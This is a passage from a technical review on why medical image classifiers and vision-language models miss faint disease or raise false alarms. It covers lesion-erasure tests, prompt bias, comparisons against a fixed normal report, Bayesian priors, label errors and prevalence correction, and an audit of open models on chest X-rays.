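|---|---|---|
| RETFound, fine-tuned | 75.3% and 80.9% | 98.4% and 0.8% |
| RETFound, linear probe | 91.9% and 76.2% | 42.4% and 93.0% |
| EyeCLIP, linear probe | 91.4% and 81.6% | 21.1% and 97.9% |

On DeepDRiD, the fine-tuned RETFound flagged nearly everyone, while the linear probe on the same network missed more than half of the diseased eyes. Neither failure was visible on IDRiD. The EyeCLIP probe still had an AUC of 0.77 on DeepDRiD, so it could rank the eyes moderately well, but the threshold it had learned on IDRiD was far too high. A hospital that buys a classifier with a fixed threshold runs the same risk when its cameras or patients differ from those in the training data.

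### Erase the lesion and ask again

A model can give the right answer without basing it on the lesion. For example, it might say that a frame from a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel) shows a polyp because an instrument in the picture suggests the doctor is about to remove one. On ordinary test images, this looks the same as recognizing the polyp.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) separated the two by editing the images. They took 219 images with an outlined lesion from public collections of colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. In one copy of each image, software filled in the lesion to blend with the surrounding tissue. In a second copy, the control, it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Each model answered the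 same yes/no question about every version, and could also refer the case to a doctor or ask for a better image.

Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images on which the model answers "absent" or refers the case, minus the same share for the control images. MedScope-4B, a small model that the team trained on images edited in this way, did so on 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the controls, for a gap of 0.758. A model that always answers "absent" scores 100% on both and has a gap of zero. So does one that always answers "present", and one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. The gap therefore measures how far the answer depends on the lesion. It doesn't show which way a model leans, and for that one needs the separate rates:

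| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions still reported | Findings reported in 288 unedited lesion-free images | Evidence sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
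| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

The nine commercial models in the study were right on 83% to 89% of the lesion images, but they still reported 41% to 62% of the lesions after the team erased them. Something else in the picture must have prompted many of these reports, because none of the models reported a finding when given the question with a plain grey image.

Some of the reports may have been correct, since erasing a tumour from an image does not remove the signs of its pressure on the surrounding brain. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of the erased images without knowing which images the team had edited, and still saw the finding on 16 of them. On the other 20, where they did not see the finding, the nine models reported it 43% of the time. This is good evidence that the models made unsupported claims, but it comes from 20 images and one specialist for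 each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is a co-author.

The unedited lesion-free images are a better guide to the false-alarm rate in practice. The commercial models reported a finding on 9% to 31% of them, though these rates may be somewhat too high. On 26 of the 288 images, at least seven of the nine models reported a finding, so a few of the "lesion-free" labels are probably wrong.

Combined with the results on lesion images, these rates give a c of −0.31 for GPT-6 Astra, −0.17 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.10 for Gemini 4 Argon. On this test, the newest models therefore leaned slightly toward disease or hardly leaned either way. But they also missed visible disease. Gurram and colleagues paired unedited colonoscopy frames from the same video, one with a polyp and one without. At one hospital, GPT-6 Astra answered "absent" or referred the case for 45% of the frames with a polyp and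 for only 75% of the frames without one. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 28% and 81%. A model with a high false-alarm rate may therefore still miss real polyps.

MedScope-4B passed this test with by far the largest gap but still defaulted to normal, answering "absent" on all 100 X-rays from a new group of patients with a pneumothorax. Only 54 of the roughly 7,000 chest X-ray examples in its first stage of training asked about pneumothorax, and the right answer to 80% of those was "absent". After the team added X-rays of 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without, a new version detected the condition in 53 of the 100 patients and wrongly reported it in 5 of 100 patients without it. On 103 pairs of colonoscopy frames from four centres, MedScope-4B did no better than the model it was built from. Erasing lesions helps check whether a model uses the evidence, but it cannot replace testing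 on unedited images of patients with and without the disease.

The method also suits only findings with a clear outline. Software can erase a polyp by filling in that area of the image, but pneumonia that spreads through a lung may remain visible after such an edit, and a pneumothorax is recognizable partly by what is missing from the image.

### Check whether the question hints at disease

Gurram and colleagues asked about some erased polyps by name and about others with a general question such as "Is there an abnormality?". The nine commercial models reported 27% of the polyps in the first group and 52% in the second. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups used different images and a "yes" to the general question can be right if another abnormality remains. Still, several studies in which models reported far too much disease also used prompts that suggested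 disease.

Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, gave 256 dental X-rays to ChatGPT-5, half of them with signs of disease around the root of a tooth. The prompt told the model to identify any abnormalities and asked for the borders and shape of the lesion. ChatGPT-5 flagged 112 of the 128 diseased teeth and 112 of the 128 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 87.5%, a specificity of 12.5% and a c of −1.15. GPT-4o had a bias of nearly the same size in the opposite direction on mild retinopathy, and d-prime was zero in both tests.

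Hassanein and colleagues found that a tooth flagged by ChatGPT-5 was no more likely to be diseased than one it had cleared, which counts against the potential they see for the model as a sensitive first screening test. The model was right much more often about lesions with a sharp, dense border, and much less often where the thin layer of bone around the root was intact. They interpret this as a sign that it misses subtle disease. That is plausible, but an intact layer of bone is also typical of a healthy tooth, so if the analysis included healthy teeth, part of this result would reflect false alarms on those teeth.

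*Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics* (Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reports on 100 brain MRI examinations of cancer patients. Half of the examinations showed a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Both models found all 50 metastases. Of the 50 examinations without a metastasis, GPT-4o correctly reported 4 as free of metastasis (8% specificity) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2 (4%).

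The study's design makes these results hard to apply to faint disease. The team gave the models one slice position per patient and, for patients with a metastasis, chose the slice where it was largest. They also included the history of cancer in the prompt and told the models to take it into account. Nelles and colleagues suspect that the history, the prompt's wording and the lack of other slices all encouraged false alarms.

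*Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* (Gillette, Lu and Heston, 2025) tested four chatbots from 2025 on 44 children's chest X-rays. The chatbots were told that each patient had suspected pneumonia and asked whether the pneumonia was bacterial or viral, before being offered "normal" as a third answer. They recognized viral pneumonia 54% of the time, bacterial pneumonia 27% and normal X-rays only 16% (18% elsewhere in the paper).

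The title makes the chatbots sound a little worse than they were. An X-ray counted as correct only if both of two readings were right. Random guessing would achieve this about 11% of the time, and the chatbots achieved it 31% of the time overall. Newer models also appear to do much better on childhood pneumonia. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores of 0.93 to 0.96 for four of them, including a version of GPT-6 Luna. A single score does not show whether the remaining errors are misses or false alarms.

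Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Haupt and colleagues asked a neutral question with "present" and "absent" as the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still reported oedema on three quarters of the X-rays that had none. But the type of question does matter for some models. *MedObvious* (2026) shows a model a grid of medical images and asks it to find the one that does not belong. In 705 of its 1,880 tasks all the images belong, and Qwen3-VL-8B got only 2.9% of these right. Yet when Gurram and colleagues asked the same model about single images, it reported a finding on only 12.5% of those without lesions and was right on 55% of those with lesions.

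Models can also lean toward "yes" when they are uncertain, as a test from outside medicine shows. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* tests whether models can tell if two photographs show the same animal. In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal look alike and photographs of different animals look different. The hard pairs reverse this, so two different leopards may appear in the same pose, with the same lighting and background. The response bias measure c was negative for 17 of the 18 models, meaning that they leaned toward "yes", and it became more negative as the pairs became harder.

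The models may have produced this result because they lean toward "yes" when uncertain, or because they detect no difference and so answer "yes, the same animal", just as a model that detects no lesion would answer "no disease". The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because "yes" always means "the same". A hospital can separate them for its own model by asking about each image twice, once with "Does this image show disease?" and once with "Is this image normal?". A model that leans toward "yes" will report too much disease under the first question and too little under the second, while one that defaults to normal will miss disease under both.

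### Compare the model with a fixed normal report

A model is not worth using if it does no better than always answering "normal", and balanced accuracy shows this directly for yes/no answers. Written reports are harder to judge because each can contain many findings. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built a baseline for such reports in *RadMatch*. They used each dataset's training reports to write one report that describes everything as normal, then used it for every patient without looking at the images.

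The RadMatch program uses a language model to split the radiologist's report and the AI draft into single findings, match them and grade the differences. Its main score is the number of significant errors per report. A significant error can be a missed finding, a wrong description or an unsupported claim, as long as it concerns something that needs at least follow-up.

Corbière and colleagues tested 13 models for CT scans on four datasets and 10 models for chest X-rays on three. In 38 of the 41 CT tests, the model made significantly more of these errors than the fixed normal report, by up to 3.2 per patient. Only two CT models did better than the normal report, both on the same collection of chest scans, with 1.67 and 1.91 errors per report compared with 2.11. For chest X-rays, the model did better in 6 of the 30 tests. On a collection from emergency and hospital patients, the best model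 made 2.08 errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the normal report.

The scoring rule explains part of this. If the radiologist's report contains *R* significant findings, the fixed normal report misses them all and makes *R* errors. A model that finds *h* of them and adds *f* unsupported ones makes *R* − *h* + *f* errors, so it beats the normal report only if *h* is larger than *f*. In an invented case with five findings, a model that finds two and adds three false ones makes six errors, while the normal report makes five. The normal report scores better even though it would have left the patient with no diagnosis. If each miss counted twice as much as a false finding, the model would do better, with an error score of 9 against 10 for the normal report.

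Counting misses and false findings equally therefore favours a model that leaves out any finding it rates as less than 50% likely. A developer who trains or selects models by such a score will tend to get one that omits faint disease. The effect grows as disease becomes rarer. On a chest X-ray collection of mostly normal studies, the fixed normal report made only 0.38 significant errors per patient and the best model made 0.37, so using the image improved the score by almost nothing. The count also gives all significant findings the same weight, whether the draft misses a blood clot in the lung or a 7-millimetre polyp in the gallbladder.

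A different weighting would not fix every model, however. CT-CHAT, a chest CT model, reported atelectasis in 57% of the patients whose radiologist had mentioned it and in 49% of those whose radiologist had not, a d-prime of only 0.2. Merlin, an abdominal CT model, reported that the uterus had been removed in 84% of all patients, and in 86% of those whose report described a prostate. In all but one dataset, the CT models found at most a quarter of the significant findings. Many of their false claims evidently came from what such reports usually contain rather than from the scan.

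Some of the unsupported claims may be real findings that the radiologist left out. On two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of these claims would have to be true or harmless for even the best-placed model to match the normal report. In a sample of 60 studies, radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors RadMatch counted. RadMatch was less reliable at judging how important errors were, and the radiologists downgraded 25 of the 100 it had called significant.

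RadMatch also reports missed and unsupported findings separately, which is more useful for a screening programme than their sum. A fixed normal report contains no unsupported findings and misses every real one. A model that misses nearly as many findings and reports almost no unsupported ones has defaulted to normal, even if its total number of errors is low.

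## Why image classifiers fall back on normal

A classifier may give a faint cancer a low score because cancer is rare and the sign is weak, or because it never learned to tell the sign from healthy tissue. A lower threshold can solve the first problem.

### Weak evidence for a rare disease

Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease after new evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the number of ill people for each healthy one:

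odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The prior is the odds of illness before the image is considered, and it depends only on prevalence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the image's appearance is among ill people than among healthy ones. An appearance equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, so an uninformative image leaves the odds unchanged from the prior.

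In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, about the rate that Blum and colleagues found in Switzerland, the prior odds of cancer are 6 to 994, or about 0.006. Suppose a faint density appears in 20% of women with cancer and 2% of women without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. For a woman with the density, the odds rise to 0.06, which is a probability of 5.7%. Among 100,000 women, for example, the density would appear in 120 of the 600 with cancer and 1,988 of the 99,400 without it, so 120 of the 2,108 women with the density would have cancer, the same 5.7%.

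A classifier with a threshold of 50% therefore classifies the image as normal, even though the sign has raised the probability of cancer almost tenfold. The probability passes 50% only if the sign's likelihood ratio exceeds 994/6, or about 166. A sign present in 20% of cancers would have to appear in fewer than 1 in 800 healthy women. An obvious tumour may well be that distinctive, but a faint density rarely is, so the misses are concentrated among the faint cases.

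### How training teaches the prior

Nobody has to tell a classifier how common the disease is. Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Imagine a group of training images that the network cannot tell apart, of which a share *q* show disease. The network has to give them all the same probability *p*, and its average penalty is

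−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative of the average penalty to zero gives *p* = *q*, so the penalty is lowest when the model's output equals the share of the group that shows disease. If that share is 5.7%, the average penalty is 0.22 at *p* = 5.7%, 0.27 at *p* = 1% and 0.69 at *p* = 50%, so training pushes the output towards 5.7% from either side. For images with no usable information, *q* is the share of the whole training set that shows disease.

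Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved this for cross-entropy and squared error. The result describes the best possible output, and they found that real networks fall short of it when the networks are too small or have too little training data. *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors* (2018) gives the same interpretation for convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier.

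A classifier can learn a low prior for each disease even from a training set that looks fairly balanced. *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025) reports that 53.8% of the 112,120 chest X-rays in the public ChestX-ray14 collection are labeled "No Finding". But a classifier for this collection usually learns a separate probability for each of 14 findings. Atelectasis is the only finding on 3.8% of the images, and pleural effusion on 3.5%. Including images with several findings raises these shares, but most of the collection is still negative for any single disease. Screening data are far more imbalanced. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) puts the expected prevalence of breast cancer at about 1% when screening starts.

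Davidian, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Dataset Size and Imbalance on CNN Performance*, trained a small convolutional network to separate chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people. They varied the share of COVID-19 images in the training set while keeping the total number constant, and tested the network on 500 images of each kind. With 10,000 training images, sensitivity was 90.8% when a fifth of them showed COVID-19, 76.6% when a tenth did and 42.2% when a twentieth did. In a run where only 1% showed COVID-19, the network classified every X-ray as normal but was still 98.9% accurate on test images with the same mix.

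Davidian and colleagues conclude that balance matters more than dataset size. I read their results differently in one respect, because the effects of share and number are hard to separate here.

Sensitivity followed the number of COVID-19 images more closely than their share. With 1,000 COVID-19 images, it was 82.4% when they made up a fifth of 5,000 images and 76.6% when they made up a tenth of 10,000. With 500, it was 33.8% (a tenth of 5,000) and 42.2% (a twentieth of 10,000). The team also kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy, which favours answering "normal" if the images used to choose it are mostly healthy.

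The prior can also bias a classifier toward disease. Four in five images in the chest X-ray collection of Bahram and colleagues showed disease, and their classifier tended to predict it.

### Whether a correct 5.7% is a fault

A score of 5.7% is calibrated if 57 of every 1,000 women who receive it have cancer. Calling all 1,000 normal then produces 57 errors, and calling them all diseased produces 943. A 50% threshold minimizes total errors, which is the right aim only if a missed cancer is no worse than a false alarm. At a threshold of 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 9 is enough to flag a case, so the same network would flag the faint density. On this view, the mistake is the 50% threshold, not the score. In 1991, Richard and Lippmann objected to the practice of counting an answer as wrong unless the output for the correct class exceeded 0.5.

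One of Davidian and colleagues' comparisons supports this view, although they draw another lesson from it. They trained the network on 100 COVID-19 patients and 100 healthy people, then on the same number of patients and 400 healthy people, and preferred the smaller, balanced set. The sensitivities and specificities below follow from their published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value):

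| Training images | Sensitivity | Specificity | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 COVID-19, 100 healthy | 62% | 70% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 100 COVID-19, 400 healthy | 29% | 94% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding more healthy images cut the network's sensitivity by more than half because it made the network more likely to label an image normal. The network still separated healthy and diseased images at least as well as before.

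*Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* (2025) describes a classifier built on 12,827 normal and 4,644 abnormal cases. It had a sensitivity of 59.6%, a specificity of 93.1% and an AUC of 0.897. If the classifier's scores for normal and abnormal cases followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would allow a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were both about 81%.

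If the threshold is the problem, rebalancing the training data should achieve little once the threshold is free to move. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, tested this on bone X-rays. They removed abnormal images until normal ones outnumbered them five to one, and chose each model's threshold to maximize F1. One network, DenseNet-169, reached a sensitivity of 64.4% and a specificity of 93.3%. Repeating abnormal images until the classes were equal raised F1 only from 0.750 to 0.755, and discarding normal images instead lowered both sensitivity and specificity. (The reported accuracy of 79.5% implies that nearly half the test images were abnormal, not a sixth as stated, but sensitivity and specificity do not depend on that mix.)

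Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found much the same in ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. Rebalancing did not systematically improve AUC, and it made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The data were patient records and measurements, so the result may not fully apply to images.

A calibrated score may still be at fault, because calibration is a weak guarantee. A network that gives every woman a probability of 0.6% is perfectly calibrated in this programme but finds no cancers. Calibration compares scores with outcomes across images with the same score, so it does not show whether a better reader could have separated the 57 cancers from the 943 healthy women. A doctor who receives only the word "normal" also cannot apply a different threshold.

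When a network gives a sign of disease its proper weight but still classifies the image as normal, the threshold is the cause. Poor labels, lost detail, rare subtypes and misleading marks can all lead the network to give a sign too little weight.

### Labels that leave out faint disease

Developers often take training labels from radiologists' reports, and a report may not mention a faint or unimportant finding. Suppose that 70% of patients whose images have a certain appearance have a disease, but reports mention it in only 60% of those who have it. Only 42% of these images carry a disease label, so training with cross-entropy pushes the classifier's score for them towards 42%. With a 50% threshold, they are classified as normal even though disease is likely.

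If the reports used as training labels mainly leave out faint cases, the classifier ranks faint disease lower relative to healthy images. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the missed patients then also produces more false alarms. If reports left out every kind of case equally often, all scores would shrink by the same factor, and a lower threshold would correct for this. Test labels from the same reports hide the problem, because a missed faint case is counted as a correct "normal".

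*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. A radiologist who reviewed images from it found that 92% of the fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The signs of degenerative disease are also subtle, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave out findings that do not matter much to the patient, which would make this particular failure fairly harmless.

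Reports do not always err towards normal. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from different sources for about 650 cases. Two image-based sets of labels contained 122 and 114 pleural effusions, while two report-based sets contained 92 and 93. The pattern reversed for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, with 110 and 66 cases in the image-based sets and 154 and 151 in the report-based sets. The two image-based sets also disagreed on atelectasis, with 44 cases in one and 165 in the other. Developers therefore have to check the labels for each disease and cannot assume that image labels are correct.

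*Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on automatically extracted labels for arm and shoulder X-rays had high specificity for rare findings but reduced sensitivity, especially for subtle ones. Rarity, faintness and label errors could each have contributed.

### Images shrunk until the lesion disappears

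Mammograms can be more than 3,500 pixels high, and developers usually shrink them to save memory and time. Davidian and colleagues' network took images of 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, a speck 10 pixels across in a full mammogram would cover less than one pixel. If no trace of the speck survives, the shrunken image provides no evidence of it (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the network can only return the prior. Changing the threshold or training more on the small images can't restore the lost detail.

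In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) trained 18 detectors at six image sizes, from 512 × 416 to 1600 × 1280 pixels, and kept the rest of each detector's set-up nearly constant. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding masses with few false detections. For the smallest third of masses, the median score rose from 0.367 at the lowest resolution to 0.441 at the highest. It rose by 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. In one mammogram with two small masses side by side, the number of detectors that found both rose from one of nine to seven of nine.

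Small masses still had the lowest scores at every resolution, so lost pixels explain only part of the difficulty. The experiment provides little evidence about screening, because every test image contained a mass and the scores measure average precision, not sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The comparison left out the 51 of 108 detector-resolution combinations that scored below 0.60 overall.

Other results show a weaker effect or none. In *Optimizing Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms* (2025), shrinking the images lowered AUC from 0.831 to 0.817, a difference that chance could explain. Those figures cover lesions of all sizes, so they could hide a larger loss among small ones. *RNNet-MST* (2026) reports that a standard network, ResNet-50, caught 138 of 171 small lung nodules (80.7%) and 176 of 217 nodules of all sizes (81.1%). Small nodules seem to make up most of the full set, which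 leaves few large ones for comparison, but these figures are no evidence that size caused the misses. Visibility also depends on more than size, since a large, hazy nodule can be harder to see than a small, distinct one.

### Rare subtypes and treatment marks

A label such as "fracture" covers cases that look very different. A model can therefore do well on the label as a whole but badly on a subtype that nobody labelled, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. Their example is a network for detecting hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases.

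Bayes' rule helps explain why a classifier is more likely to miss a rare subtype. Suppose that 6% of the cancers in the screening example belong to a subtle type with a sign of its own, and that the sign is no more common in other cancers than in healthy women. For the sign to raise the probability of cancer above 50%, it would have to be about 2,750 times more common in the subtle type than in healthy women. The network also has few examples of the sign to learn from, and failing to learn it barely raises the average penalty. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that developers also often lack the records they would need to identify such subgroups.

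Visible signs of treatment cause a more dangerous version of this problem. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The cases without a drain matter far more, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a drained one is usually harmless.

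A network that relies on the drain will treat its absence as evidence of health. If 80% of pneumothorax patients and a hypothetical 4% of other patients had a drain, the absence of one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.96, or about 0.2. The odds of pneumothorax would fall by a factor of almost five in the patients who still need treatment. The 80% figure may not hold for the whole collection. Kale and Bajwa used two vision-language models to look for drains in 150 of its pneumothorax X-rays, and each detected one in slightly more than half.

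Adding cases from other collections can create a similar shortcut. Developers sometimes do this when they have too few cancer images, and *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* uses two such collections. If most of the cancer images come from other machines, a network can learn to recognize the machine, and it may then give a low score to a cancer imaged on the hospital's own equipment.

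### When prevalence differs between training and use

A classifier carries the prevalence of its training set with it. Developers often train on equal numbers of ill and healthy people and then sell the system for screening, and a system from a screening programme may end up in a clinic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. If *p* is the classifier's output, *t* the prevalence in training and *u* the prevalence in use, the corrected probability is

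(*u*/*t*) *p* / [(*u*/*t*) *p* + ((1 − *u*)/(1 − *t*)) (1 − *p*)]

In odds, this means dividing by the training prior and multiplying by the new one. Suppose the classifier from the screening example, trained at a prevalence of 0.6%, moves to a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer. It still gives the faint density 5.7%. The formula weights the diseased side by 0.20/0.006 = 33.3 and the healthy side by 0.80/0.994 = 0.805, which gives 1.90 / (1.90 + 0.76), or 71%. Without the correction, the clinic would call a patient normal who probably has cancer. The same sign, with its likelihood ratio of 10, gives these results:

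| Prevalence in training | Prevalence in use | Output without correction | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.6% | 20% | 5.7% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 91% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 91% | 71% |

In the third row, a classifier trained on balanced data flags the faint density in screening, with about 16 false alarms for each cancer. Correcting its output to 5.7% makes the probability right, but if the threshold stays at 50%, the classifier defaults to normal. Saerens and colleagues judged their correction method by accuracy, which can stay high despite such misses. Anyone who corrects the probabilities also has to choose a new threshold, by weighing the harm of a missed disease against that of a false alarm.

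The formula assumes that ill people look the same in both places, and that healthy people do too. This assumption often fails between a clinic and a screening programme, where disease tends to be less advanced. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) found that the correction does not always help in classifying cells. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that it works when developers have rebalanced the data by discarding healthy cases, but not when they have used SMOTE, which invents new diseased cases by blending existing ones. The invented cases change the pattern the model learns for disease. The correction matters most when disease is faint. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that it may matter little when the two classes are easy to separate.

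The correction also does not fix a score that was wrong to begin with. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size when prevalence changes, while the error in the probability can grow or shrink. If a network gives the faint density a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 10, the mistake lowers the probability from 5.7% to 2.9% in screening, and by much more in the clinic, from 71% to 56%.

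A hospital may not know its own prevalence. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled images. Their method starts with the training prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new prevalence, and repeats until the figure settles. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal classes. When the true share was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share. The overestimate of 4.7 percentage points did little harm there, but in a screening programme with a prevalence of 0.6%, an error of that size would be nearly eight times the true figure. Such a programme would do better to use its own records of confirmed cancers, including interval cancers.

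## Why language models that read images report normal

A classifier turns an image directly into a score. In a vision-language model, an image encoder first converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model then combines these with the question and writes an answer. Such a model can therefore miss a disease because the encoder captures too little of the lesion, or because the language model writes "no" even though the encoder passed on good evidence for "yes". A different prompt or threshold may fix the second problem, but it can't recover information about the lesion that the encoder never captured.

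The most detailed evidence comes from Kale and Bajwa's audit of five open models, published in November 2026. Two of the models missed all 432 collapsed lungs.

### Five models and seven findings

Kale and Bajwa took their X-rays from ChestX-ray14. They drew 72 for each combination of sex (two), age band (three), finding (seven) and label (present or absent), which makes 84 combinations and 6,048 questions. Each finding had 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that did not, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

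The five models were MedGemma-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lingshu-7B, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and MedVLM-R1. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra medical training, so any difference between these three comes from training and not from the design of the network. MedVLM-R1 answered "yes" to only 83 of the 6,048 questions, too few for a comparison by finding. The other four had these sensitivities:

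| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule (a small round spot) | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
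| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision appears much better at detecting atelectasis than pneumothorax, but its balanced accuracy was about 50% on both. It must therefore have also reported atelectasis in roughly 48% of the X-rays without it. The share of "yes" answers varied from zero to about half depending on which finding the question named, while the X-ray itself made almost no difference. The X-ray also made almost no difference for nodules, masses and effusions, where the model nearly always answered "no".

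### Prompts, pixels and model size

Kale and Bajwa tested several simple explanations for the total failure on pneumothorax, including the wording of the prompt. They tried four prompts: the standard one, a bare question, a demand for a one-word answer, and an instruction to act as a clinician. Qwen2.5-VL did not answer "yes" once in 1,728 attempts on X-rays with a pneumothorax. With the one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT-Vision flagged 79.2% of the nodules and 69.4% of the effusions, but only 6.2% of the pneumothoraces. False alarms for nodules and effusions rose by about as much as detections, so the prompt had lowered the threshold for reporting those findings without improving discrimination.

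Neither low resolution nor the presence of other diseases explains why Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax. The only sign of a pneumothorax is often a thin line at the edge of the lung, which could be lost when the standard test shrank each X-ray to 512 × 512 pixels. But the model also found none of 100 cases at the full 1,024 pixels. On the 210 X-rays where pneumothorax was the only finding, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision again scored zero, while MedGemma detected 35.2% and Lingshu 60.0%.

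The two models' "no" to pneumothorax does not come from a general preference for the word, since both correctly answered "yes" every time they were asked whether the picture was a chest X-ray and whether it showed a human ribcage. On everyday photographs, *VaPR* (2025) even reports the opposite tendency, with a version of Qwen2.5-VL tending to answer "Yes" when the right answer was "No".

Qwen2.5-VL improved only a little with size. The 72-billion-parameter version, about ten times the size of the smaller one, found 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces (4.4%), and its balanced accuracy was 51.6%. MedGemma improved more, from 37.7% at 4 billion parameters to 56.5% at 27 billion.

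Faint disease would be the natural explanation, and the second dataset, SIIM-ACR, allows a test of it because radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa sorted the 432 cases by the area of the outline into three groups of 144:

| Model | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 84.7% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| MedGemma | 39.6% | 46.5% | 54.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0% | 0% | 0% |
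| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MedGemma's sensitivity rose with lesion size, as expected of a model that misses faint disease. Lingshu's did not rise consistently, and the two failing models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, missed even the largest cases, a group of 144 in which the pneumothorax covered between 1.2% and 7.2% of the image. Area is only a rough measure of how visible a pneumothorax is, but some of these must have been easy to see, so faintness cannot be the whole explanation for those two models' misses.

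### How firm the "no" was

A model may answer "no" by a narrow margin or a wide one. Kale and Bajwa measured this with the probabilities that each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

margin = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A margin of zero means the two words are equally likely, and a negative margin means "No" is more likely. The first word appears to predict the whole answer fairly well. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) tested models on chest X-rays and eye scans and found that the first word's probabilities agreed closely with the models' full replies.

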